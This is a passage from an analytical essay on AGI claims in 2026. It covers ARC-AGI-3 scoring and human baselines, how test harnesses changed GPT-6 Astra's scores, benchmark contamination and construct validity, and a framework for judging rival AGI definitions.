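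A claimant who picks the tests has the opposite bias. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) notes that Astra came third on an independent composite index from Artificial Analysis, five points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Someone who wanted a single figure for a press briefing could truthfully have presented Astra as nearly perfect or as third best. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites research showing that selective reporting by commercial developers distorted the rankings on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between models' answers. An outside body that gives every model the same tasks and publishes the results removes most of a claimant's freedom to select favorable results, but a company's own demonstrations do not.

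### How people did

ARC Prize recruited members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco, without selecting for skill at puzzles. Its paper, *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, reports that the staff never mentioned AI testing to them. Each 90-minute session paid between $115 and $140, plus $5 for each game solved. Participants had one attempt at each game, were prompted to stop after 20 minutes and had to stop after 30. They got through about nine games on average. The paper counts 486 participants and 2,893 attempts.

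Few benchmarks have human data as good as ARC-AGI-3's. *CogArena* (2026), which tests AI agents on experiments from psychology, takes most of its human baselines from published studies rather than from people who did its versions of the tasks. It warns that its visual recognition task is probably easier than the original, which would make the agents look better in comparison with people. ARC-AGI-3 avoids this problem because people and models played the same games. Outsiders can also collect their own human data on the 25 games ARC Prize has made public. For *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), researchers paid 64 people online to play these games while thinking aloud, and gathered 144 winning runs.

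The human result is weaker than "Humans can solve 100%" suggests, because the phrase means only that at least one person could solve each game. A typical participant failed more games than they finished. ARC Prize released recordings of 342 attempts at the public games, and only 145 (42%) reached the end. All ten people who tried the game r11l solved it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did.

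A system that played like the median participant would therefore score well below 100%. Astra scored 99.9%, so it did much better on these games than a typical person. If AGI requires only the ability of an average adult, 100% on ARC-AGI-3 is too high a pass mark.

### Counting moves

ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a system wins as well as whether it wins. For each level $l$, the human baseline $h_l$ is the median number of moves among the people who completed that level. If the system takes $a_l$ moves, its score for the level is

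$$S_l = \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

If people need 10 moves, a system that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. A system that beats the human baseline can earn up to 115% on a level, which makes up for slightly weak performance elsewhere in the game. The baseline was originally the second-best player's move count. ARC Prize switched to the median because one lucky run could set an unfair standard, and also raised the cap from 100% to 115%. Together, the two changes added about half a percentage point to scores.

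Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the fifth a weight of 5/15, and the score for the game can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the system completed. The benchmark score is the average over all the games. Suppose one system finishes all five levels but always takes twice as many moves as the baseline, while another matches the baseline on four levels and never finishes the fifth. The first system scores 25% and the second scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/15, or 67%. The second scores higher even though only the first finishes the game, so the benchmark score can't be read as the share of games a system can win.

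Squaring the ratio penalizes extra moves more heavily. If the score fell in simple proportion to them, a program that took twice as many moves as people would still get half marks, and near-random trial and error would score higher than it should. But the rule counts only moves. It doesn't count reasoning between moves, however long, or practice before the test, although Chollet's own definition of intelligence takes practice into account. In one of its runs, Astra used fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It needed less play than people did to learn these particular games, but the score doesn't show how many similar games it had encountered in training.

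A system can also win a level without understanding it. ARC Prize reviewed 160 recordings of two earlier models and found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had completed the first level of one game in 37 moves while acting on the false theory that clicking teleported its character. On the second level, where the player has to match and push shapes, the model never recovered. The heavier weights on later levels reduce the credit for such flukes. Outsiders can also replay the recordings to see how a system earned its score.

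### One model, several scores

ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses. The standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that the developer designed for its own model. For Astra, it preserves hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. Users can set how much Astra reasons before it answers, and ARC Prize tested six settings. The costs below are rounded to the nearest $100.

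| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

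Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the standard harness by 34 points, so memory made more difference than thinking time. Constantin also objects to a comparison widely shared after the launch, between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because the first figure comes from the adapter and the second from the standard harness. With both models in the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months, which is still a very large improvement.

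The best standard run cost about $475 for each of the 55 hidden games, and the best adapter run cost about $342. ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted. Astra would therefore rate well below a person if efficiency included money or energy, regardless of how many moves it made.

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the company was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve long-standing problems in mathematics but did so badly at puzzle games. The harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. It also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 explained in *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026). When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score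 rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that every customer can use, as long as the tester reports them along with the cost. Settings would then differ between developers, which he called "a potential parity issue" but tolerable.

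A harness built around the games can raise scores far more. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness that makes a model write out each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens on screen, and use it to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. That score is somewhat inflated because Zeng and colleagues reran the weakest games with more reasoning and kept the better result. Even so, the same model has scored 13%, 38% and 95% on the same 25 games. A sceptic who quoted the 13% score in July as proof that AI couldn't learn like a person was relying on a result that partly reflected the harness.

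The gains don't always carry over to other games. In ARC Prize's trials, a harness from Duke University took Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents, built on a freely available model, that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. That is higher than Astra's standard score, although the conditions differ. Frieder attributes the result to many separate design and training choices. Some of the intelligence behind it is therefore Frieder's, which is why ARC Prize keeps such systems off its official leaderboard. Running a benchmark can also take little compute, since this entry needed one graphics processor for nine hours.

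Which of Astra's two scores to use depends on the purpose. ARC Prize holds that a future AGI should need only its own notes, which supports using the standard score. The adapter score is better suited to claims about the product customers use, because they get the memory features too. Hendrycks and colleagues, who regard workarounds for missing memory as creating an illusion of generality, would have reason to prefer the lower score.

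Chance may also affect the score, because ARC Prize's testing policy provides for one run per setting, with no averaging. In the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little, an odd result that suggests a repeat might give a different score. If someone had declared in advance that 60% in the standard harness would count as AGI, the verdict would have depended on a margin of less than three points in a single run. The policy also limits a run to $10,000, and all of Astra's runs cost more.

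### From under 1% to 100%

ARC Prize's *Results* page lists scores for models released since June 2026. Together with the scores from launch and May, these show how quickly scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose. The page has one column for the benchmark and doesn't identify the harness used for each score, although the testing policy promises clear labels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the latest result, a score of 100% by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with the adapter.

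| Month (2026) | Model | Score on hidden games | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
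| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not stated |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.00% | Provider Adapter |

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when systems score so high that it no longer separates them. ARC-AGI-1 took years to become saturated. The winner of its first public competition, in 2020, scored about 20%, and the best entry in 2024 scored 53.5%. On ARC-AGI-2, the winning score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. ARC-AGI-3 became saturated in about six months.

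A saturated benchmark can make models with different abilities look equally capable. On the *Results* page, ten releases tie at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest ARC-AGI benchmark. Of those ten, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 35% on ARC-AGI-3, while GPT-6.2 scored 100%.

ARC Prize's remedy is to keep making new versions. It describes the series as a measure of the "residual gap" between AI and people, and calls that gap a moving target. New versions keep the scores informative, but they also mean that no version is the final test. The series would naturally end when designers can no longer find tasks that people manage easily and machines don't, and nobody can fix a date or a pass mark for that in advance. A saturated test still has some use, because a new model that failed ARC-AGI-1 today would be easy to rule out as AGI.

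### Contamination

A model can score well on a benchmark by recalling test questions it saw in training, a problem researchers call contamination. The usual defence is a hidden test set. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 both had one, but the ARC Prize Foundation believes that the developers of the leading models got around it, by accident or on purpose. A developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles in the same style, then train on the solutions that a program confirms, repeating this millions of times. The model has then practised on the same kind of puzzle as the hidden questions, even though it has never seen those questions.

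The paper's evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model, correctly referred to 3 as green while solving an ARC-AGI task. ARC-AGI represents colours as numbers, but the model's instructions mentioned neither the benchmark nor its colour code. Material from ARC-AGI had evidently been in the model's training data, though this evidence doesn't show how much, if at all, that raised its score.

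The ARC-AGI-3 designers deliberately made the hidden games unlike the public ones. Of the 110 hidden games, 55 are for testing commercial models and 55 are for the competition. ARC Prize requires developers whose models it tests to agree not to keep any of the data, but it admits that games sent to outside servers may leak over time. It publishes no official scores on the public games. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

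ARC Prize also checks the gap between a model's public and hidden scores, because an unexpected gap can be a sign of overfitting. The check works only if the testers know which set is harder, and ARC Prize's documents contradict each other on this. The April paper describes the hidden games as significantly more difficult, while the testing policy describes the public ones as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones in the standard harness. That gap is expected if the paper is right, but if the policy is right, it may be a sign that the model had an unfair advantage on the public set.

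Keeping test questions secret can't prevent a developer from training a model on similar ones, since the developer can write them from the public examples. Independent examiners can still check for this by rewording questions, which takes little effort and can be done by anyone with access to the model. Kearns cites several studies in which paraphrasing questions, or changing the names in arithmetic problems, changed models' scores drastically. A person who understands the problem would hardly notice such changes, so a large drop after rewording is good evidence that the original score overstated the model's ability.

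### Averages and pass marks

Equal averages can hide different abilities, as with the psychometric totals of Hendrycks and colleagues. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, point out that one system may fail only at the hardest tasks and another only at trivial ones. They recommend plotting a model's success against the difficulty of the task:

$$\psi_M(h) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f_M(t) \mid \text{difficulty of } t = h\,]$$

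Here $f_M(t)$ is how well model $M$ does on task $t$, and $\psi_M(h)$ is its average success on tasks of difficulty $h$. A dependable system's curve stays high up to some level of difficulty and then drops sharply, while an erratic system's successes and failures are scattered across the range. This difference matters for a claim that AGI has arrived, because a system that fails only at research mathematics may well match an ordinary person, while one that proves theorems but can't follow simple directions doesn't. The weak point of the proposal is its difficulty scale. Dhar and colleagues need a single order of difficulty for people and machines, but tasks that are trivial for people can be hard for machines.

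Pass marks raise a similar problem. ARC Prize set 85% on ARC-AGI-2 as the mark for its grand prize, and four teams passed it in 2026 with programs that run offline. The mark was a sensible target for a competition, but reaching it doesn't correspond to any particular change in a system's intelligence. ARC-AGI-3's threshold is better grounded, because a score of 100% means doing at least as well as the people who completed each level. Hardly any other benchmark has a top mark based on how people did on the same tasks.

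### From the tasks to the ability

The last step, inferring a general ability from a score, depends on construct validity, meaning whether the test measures the ability it is intended to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles about language-model benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. It warns that where construct validity is low, a high score "may be irrelevant or even misleading", and that weak links between tasks and abilities lead to poorly supported scientific claims and bad policy. It calls for better practice and reporting, and provides a checklist for benchmark designers.

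*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks using two ideas from the social sciences. Convergent validity means that scores on tests of the same ability should agree, and discriminant validity means that scores on tests of different abilities should not simply rise and fall together.

GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, though both are meant to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. The gap probably has three causes: the ARC-AGI-3 games require exploring and setting goals, as their designers intended, while the static ARC-AGI-2 puzzles don't; training on similar puzzles inflated the ARC-AGI-2 score; and the test harness lowered the ARC-AGI-3 score. A declaration of AGI based on the 92.5% would have been hard to reconcile with the 7.8%.

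Kearns applied psychologists' methods for modelling human abilities to a large collection of language-model results. One common factor dominated, but it appeared to be a stand-in for model size. Bigger models do better at almost everything, and that alone can make scores rise together. A revised method that separates size from ability predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than an existing method based on scaling. Kearns is still optimistic about using many benchmarks together, arguing that many imperfect measurements give a better estimate than one. That holds when the errors are independent, but if contamination inflates most of the scores, averaging them won't remove the inflation.

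Dhar and colleagues compared models' ARC-AGI scores with their rankings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and found that a model that does better on one doesn't necessarily do better on the other. They take this as a reason to stop trying to measure intelligence and test breadth directly instead. The mismatch is weaker evidence than they suggest, because LMArena records which answers users like, and users can like an answer that isn't intelligent.

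Researchers also disagree about which ability ARC-AGI-3 tests. The foundation designed it to test reasoning, and argues that perception isn't what limits models, since they can solve games through the same interface when given the right harness. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) concludes that the scores depend on perception, not planning. People see a picture on a screen, while a model may receive the same scene as thousands of colour codes. If perception is the obstacle, some of the low scores in the spring reflected difficulty identifying objects, and some of the later improvement came from better perception rather than faster learning.

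ARC Prize gives a simpler reason why saturating its benchmark doesn't prove that a system is AGI. Unlike much of life, the games are small and deterministic, so the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, and each has a fixed goal that a player can reach. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) makes the same distinction between "closed worlds", where the task is well specified, and open ones, where goals conflict and the rules keep changing. It treats benchmark results as probably necessary for a claim of AGI but never enough. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself.

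The foundation was quicker to draw a conclusion from low scores. When it released its human data, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." The two positions are consistent if success at the games is necessary for AGI but not sufficient. But the harness results also weaken the conclusion that AGI has not been reached, because a model that fails in one set-up may succeed in another.

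Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes two kinds of reproducibility, which help show which conclusions about Astra are safe. The first requires that repeating an experiment gives similar numbers. AI research does comparatively well here because researchers can copy code, data and models. ARC Prize's open-source testing software is an example, although the hidden games limit what outsiders can repeat. The second is more demanding and requires the conclusion to hold when the set-up changes. Astra's large lead over GPT-5.6 Sol holds with both harnesses, but its parity with the human baseline holds only with the adapter.

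## The case for checkable conditions, and the replies

Several writers hold that the condition for AGI should come before the claim. Their argument has three premises:

1. Rival definitions of AGI give opposite verdicts on the same system.
2. More test results cannot show which definition to use.
3. People with a stake in the verdict gain if they can choose the definition after seeing the results.
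4. Therefore people should fix the condition, and agree on who judges it, before the results come in.

### Who makes the argument

J. E. Aguilera Briones, a business administration researcher in Mexico, makes the fullest case for checkable conditions in the June 2026 paper *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. Others had already made parts of this case, and they differ on whether to keep the term "AGI".

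Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the future of AI in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, denied in January 2026 that AGI had arrived, because Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the best models, couldn't do some useful things that people do, such as running a profitable vending machine. But Cotra found the term too vague for the dispute to be very interesting, and proposed a more concrete milestone: a population of AI systems that could maintain and copy itself indefinitely if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, and expects many people who say AGI is already here to find that forecast crazy. The milestone therefore makes clear a disagreement about AI that is hard to see when people argue only about whether AGI has arrived. It could still be hard to tell when the milestone has been reached, since Cotra expects a period when AI does most of the work in its own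 supply chain and nobody knows whether the few people still involved are replaceable.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, would drop the term "AGI." Toner compares AGI to a cloud. People could agree on what they were pointing at from far away, but today's systems are inside it, meeting some definitions and falling well short of others. Toner thinks people who expect AI to transform the world should name the development that would do it, such as the full automation of AI research. Toner still finds "superintelligence" useful because existing systems are far enough from it. A commenter on Toner's post was less hopeful, having already seen people change that word's meaning to suit themselves.

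Alex Vikoulov, who published a book on aligning superintelligence in 2026, wants to keep the term AGI but restrict its use. In Lifeboat Foundation's *Beyond the AI Hype*, a reply to Huang's March claim, Vikoulov argues that people should recognise AGI only when a system meets three benchmarks. Neither that post nor a companion piece, Lifeboat Foundation's *How Close Are We to Human-Level AI?*, lists the benchmarks, so they can't settle a public dispute over whether a system qualifies. The first post defines AGI as a system that transfers knowledge between domains, reasons abstractly, adapts to uncertain surroundings and introspects on its own reasoning, but an outsider would struggle to confirm the introspection. The companion piece describes AGI as a continuum rather than a fixed point, which makes it harder to say when anyone should declare it.

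### Opposite verdicts on one system

The definitions disagree about real systems much as they did about the hypothetical Heron. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese article published a week after Astra's launch, compares definitions from OpenAI, Chollet, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and reports that six evaluations of Astra point to six different conclusions. The verdict can change even within one evaluation. Astra could work independently for 12 hours if a 50% success rate was enough, but for only 70 minutes if 80% was required.

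Small differences in wording affect forecasts too. Aguilera Briones cites a survey, published in 2024, in which AI researchers made forecasts for two descriptions that many readers would take to mean nearly the same thing. The median forecast for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047, while the forecasts for the full automation of labour did not reach a 50% chance until 2116.

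Toner explains that the definitions now conflict because AI has progressed unevenly. If it had advanced evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, a system would have satisfied all of them at roughly the same time. Actual systems are far better at some things than others, so they can satisfy some definitions but not others. The choice between definitions will matter until a system is good enough to satisfy them all.

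### What test results can and cannot settle

A test that measures how quickly a system learns a new game can't settle whether AGI should mean learning quickly or doing most paid work. In 2023 researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Aguilera Briones observes that in the argument that followed, people mostly agreed on what the model could do but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

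Aguilera Briones compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts in 1956. These are terms from politics, art and morality that competent speakers keep disputing because applying them is partly a value judgement. AGI may not meet all of Gallie's conditions, but the argument depends only on the prediction that more evidence won't end the dispute.

This premise is true only in a narrow sense, because results can rule out a definition even though they can't establish which one is right. World-class chess once seemed a good sign of thought, until Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 and showed that a machine could play superb chess and do nothing else. Such results also weaken the conclusion, because people who fix a condition early do so when they know least about which abilities go together.

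### Who gains from choosing late

Brockman left the choice of definition open. When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term that OpenAI loses nothing by using. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads Brockman more charitably, as making a historical claim. The first smartphone began an era without every feature of later ones, and Astra may have done the same. On either reading, no test result could have proved Brockman wrong in September.

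The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, predicted this pressure more than a year earlier. Companies had promised AGI within a few years, and part of their market value might depend on that promise, so they could gain by declaring some system to be AGI and lose by failing to. Wu (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, similarly treats the September announcements as a way to influence investors and markets.

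These motives don't prove that anyone has picked a definition in bad faith, and some favor declaring AGI while others favor denying it. As Aguilera Briones points out, a company may want AGI to have arrived when it is raising money and to be far off when it is talking to regulators. Critics who have spent years predicting failure have reputations to protect. Choosing a condition early doesn't solve the problem by itself, because a developer can announce a condition in January that it already knows its next model will meet, which is why the conclusion mentions the judge as well as the timing.

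Aguilera Briones limits the conclusion to claims that AGI has arrived and to rules or contracts that depend on such claims. Researchers can study deception in AI models without deciding whether any model is AGI. The right condition also depends on its purpose. Someone designing an early safety alarm should tolerate some false alarms, while a court deciding who owes whom money should not.

### A framework for judging definitions

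Aguilera Briones turns the argument into a procedure, the Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI (DAF-AGI), for judging definitions rather than AI systems. An evaluator rates each definition high, partial or low on five criteria and writes down the reasons.

| Criterion | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| Test (operationalizability) | It states a test or threshold whose result others could reproduce | Nothing would count as failing |
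| Breadth (generality) | It fixes a wide range of domains in advance, or requires success in conditions the system did not prepare for | Success on tasks chosen at the time of the claim is enough |
| Autonomy | It states clearly whether the system must act on its own | It does not mention autonomy |
| Standard | It specifies the people or other yardstick precisely enough for a test | A claimant can choose the yardstick after seeing the results |
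| Stability | It sets the threshold in advance, and revisions leave a record and apply only to later results | Someone can change the threshold afterwards, or without a record |

The autonomy criterion assesses how clear a definition is, not which answer it gives, so a definition that openly allows AGI to wait for instructions can get full marks. There is no total score, because a total would hide the differences the evaluator is trying to expose. A definition with a low rating is poorly suited to settling public disputes, but it may still describe intelligence well.

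Alongside the ratings, the evaluator writes an unscored governance audit. It covers who wrote the definition, what they stand to gain from a verdict, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may revise the definition. Aguilera Briones separates the audit from the ratings because a company with money at stake can still write a technically good definition.

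The paper groups definitions by what each counts as an achievement, and rates one example from each group. The table shortens the audit entries.

| Group and example | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Standard | Stability | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance: a composite of common statements | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | No single author to audit |
| Economic: OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | OpenAI wrote it and controls revisions; no certifier |
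| Levels: Morris and colleagues | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | Mainly one company's work; no outside appeal |
| Psychometric: Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | Independent theory, but its adapters do the testing |
| Learning efficiency: Chollet and ARC-AGI | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | Non-profit with a public contest; designers control the tasks |
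| Refusal to set a threshold: *Unsocial Intelligence* | Low | – | – | – | – | Nothing to certify |

The last row covers a 2024 paper arguing that definitions of intelligence express contested values, so a single shared definition may not be desirable. Aguilera Briones includes it as a boundary case. ARC-AGI gets only a partial rating for stability because its designers changed the difficulty between versions. They did so openly, but scores from one version aren't comparable with scores from the next.

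DAF-AGI gives its two top-rated definitions, the psychometric and the learning-efficiency, identical ratings, yet they can classify the same system differently, as they do with Heron once it has a good memory. DAF-AGI can therefore help rule out weak definitions, but it provides no basis for choosing between these two.

Some of the ratings are open to challenge. ARC-AGI's "high" rating for its test looks generous, given how much Astra's score depended on the harness. The performance definition did badly, but Aguilera Briones had assembled that version from common phrases, and nobody had proposed it. Chen and colleagues published an argument of this kind that uses individual people as the yardstick and three tiers of evidence, and it would probably do better.

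### One claim under the framework

Aguilera Briones then tries the procedure on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim is also a reconstruction, meant to capture a common line of reasoning from 2023 to 2025.

A claim that AGI has arrived can succeed under a performance definition if people accept the chosen tasks as broad enough. Under OpenAI's economic definition, the question can't be settled without evidence that AI is replacing workers on a large scale. Morris and colleagues rated the systems they assessed as Emerging, which is below Competent, the level that fits most earlier ideas of AGI. The psychometric test showed serious gaps, especially in long-term memory. The best entry in ARC Prize's 2025 contest scored 24% on puzzles that people find easy. Writers who reject any threshold would refuse to answer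 yes or no.

The claim is persuasive partly because it combines a demanding standard with a lenient way of counting. Hendrycks and colleagues also use "a well-educated adult" as their standard, but they require a system to match that adult across all ten domains, while the claim requires only wins on many separate tasks. A system that beats the adult on 80 tasks out of 100 but remembers nothing from yesterday would satisfy the claim and fail their psychometric test.

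A defender could answer that the strict definitions set an absurdly high bar for a system that already does most of what educated adults do for a living. Aguilera Briones accepts this as a legitimate argument for a different definition, as long as the people who make it do so openly and disclose any interest in the outcome.

This evidence comes from 2024 and 2025 sources, and some of it is out of date. AI now does far better on ARC Prize's puzzles, so the 24% no longer counts against current systems. DeepMind's rating has lasted longer. Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that the 2025 update of the Levels paper still rated AI as Emerging. The point about mixing a strict standard with lenient counting doesn't depend on any score.

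The more serious limit is that Aguilera Briones alone selected, grouped and rated the definitions and ran the demonstration. No independent evaluators have shown that they would reach the same ratings, and no institution has adopted the procedure. To check whether the grouping produced the mismatch in the claim, Aguilera Briones sorted the definitions again into those that reward output and those that reward underlying capacity, and the mismatch remained. But both groupings are the author's own and preserve the distinction on which the finding depends, so Aguilera Briones calls this a sensitivity check rather than a test of robustness.

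The framework is itself also open to audit. Its author, Aguilera Briones, would benefit professionally if governments used it, and the choice of criteria expresses a view of what definitions are for. Aguilera Briones discloses the professional interest and replies that DAF-AGI never certifies a system as AGI, so its author gains nothing from a particular verdict. That answers the charge of having a stake in the outcome, but Aguilera Briones concedes that it doesn't show these are the right five criteria.

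The interest in question is a research programme on how countries can govern imported technology. Aguilera Briones uses "definitional sovereignty" for a country's capacity to contest, certify and revise the definitions it adopts. The 19 countries in a Latin American AI index produce about 6.6% of world output but receive about 1.12% of AI investment, and they mostly take their definitions from elsewhere. Huxiu makes a related complaint that China has had no part in defining AGI, although its models are catching up quickly. If a country wrote a foreign laboratory's definition into law and agreed to follow the laboratory's updates, the laboratory could change what the law covered.

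### Moving the goalposts

Many people who think AI has already reached human level say that sceptics keep moving the goalposts. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) opens with a version of this complaint, saying that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike if they had seen it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that whenever machines acquire an ability that seemed uniquely human, people dismiss it as a mechanical trick. Vikoulov objects to such shifting thresholds because AGI will always be one step away if it means whatever still makes people feel special.

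Fixing the condition in advance is supposed to stop this, but the Turing test suggests that may not be enough. Turing described the test in 1950, and GPT-4.5 passed it in 2025, with outsiders as judges. Scientific American reports that this "barely made the news". The pass settled almost nothing, even though people had known the condition for 75 years, because hardly anyone had agreed to accept the result. Marcus and Brundage's bet is more likely to settle their disagreement, since both men accepted the ten tasks in writing. A declaration addressed to the whole world would need much wider agreement than a bet, because a condition binds only the people who accept it.

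Some changes of standard are justified. People who stopped treating chess as a sign of general intelligence after 1997 had learned that a machine could play it well without being generally intelligent. The stability criterion in DAF-AGI offers a way to separate honest revision from evasion. Anyone who changes the standard must do so on the record and apply the new version only to later systems. Under that rule, a sceptic may decide that the Turing test was too easy and propose a harder one, but shouldn't pretend that GPT-4.5 failed the original. The rule applies equally to enthusiasts. Cotra thinks the term "practically begs to be watered down", and Huang's September post left out the billion-dollar standard on which he had based his March claim.

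Developers can game a condition just as they can game a benchmark. Narayanan and Kapoor object that definitions based on test performance encourage companies to build systems that beat the tests without being useful. A published condition creates the same incentive. If running a vending machine at a profit counted as AGI, some developer would train a model almost entirely on that task. Secret tasks reduce this risk, but then the public has to trust whoever keeps them. So fixing a condition early leaves most of the weaknesses of testing in place.

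### Disagreement as evidence about the system

Some people see the dispute over AGI as a sign that AI is close to it. In their view, people argue about whether Astra is AGI because it is near the boundary, whereas nobody had that argument about a 1990s spam filter. Toner's image of the cloud is consistent with this, since definitions that agreed when AGI was distant diverge as it gets closer. Huxiu argues instead that the range of verdicts shows AI hasn't crossed the threshold, because the argument would be over if it had.

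Both inferences rely too heavily on what people say. A dispute can persist after a system has crossed a reasonable threshold, because some participants use another threshold or would lose something if they conceded. It can also begin before any system is close, because a company has something to sell. Even if disagreement shows that a system is close, that is no objection to fixing a condition. People can disagree about whether a 17-year-old is an adult because the case is close, which is why the law sets an age.

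In *Quacks, Ergo Duck*, Pesce (2026) goes further and treats the failure of AI tests as proof that AGI exists. Psychologists have struggled for 150 years to measure human general intelligence, because it is hard to divide into parts and no single test captures all of it. AI researchers now face the same difficulties, and Pesce concludes that they must also be measuring general intelligence.

The similarity is real, but tests fail for other reasons too. A student who has seen the exam paper will also exceed the test section by section. ARC Prize believes that training on similar puzzles helped models get past its earlier benchmarks, and some models that had saturated ARC-AGI-1 still did badly on ARC-AGI-3. If the saturation had come from general intelligence, those models should have coped better with the new games. Under Pesce's argument, a badly designed test could also count in a system's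 favour.

### AGI as no milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that any threshold is worth declaring. They say the atomic bomb was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because an explosion is impossible to miss and has immediate effects, and they expect neither to be true of AGI.

Their main reason is that a technology changes the economy only as people adopt it. Electricity and computing took decades to spread, while companies developed products, trained workers and reorganised. Releasing a new model doesn't immediately remove these delays. Even in the Industrial Revolution, which was remarkable for how long growth lasted, annual growth averaged below 3%.

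They then find a flaw in each of three ways to define AGI:

- A definition based on impact, such as OpenAI's, describes the state of the world rather than the system. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on people.
- A definition based on internal workings, such as whether the system truly understands causes, is hard to apply because nobody can observe those workings well enough. Tests of behaviour are a poor substitute, since a system can pass them without having the inner qualities.
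- A definition based on test performance rewards success on the tests, which may not carry over to useful work.

They conclude that people could meaningfully identify AGI only in retrospect, once its effects are visible. Wu reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy doubts even hindsight would help. Karpathy expects AGI to blend into existing growth without an identifiable turning point.

Some of the essay's evidence is out of date. The essay appeared in May 2025, when OpenAI's o3 was new, and cites the lack of a useful travel-booking agent as a sign of how far AI had to go. But its argument about adoption doesn't depend on how good o3 was. There is also newer evidence for the gap between test scores and practical judgement. Huxiu describes an AI that ran a San Francisco shop by itself. It fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave too freely and lost $62,000 in four months.

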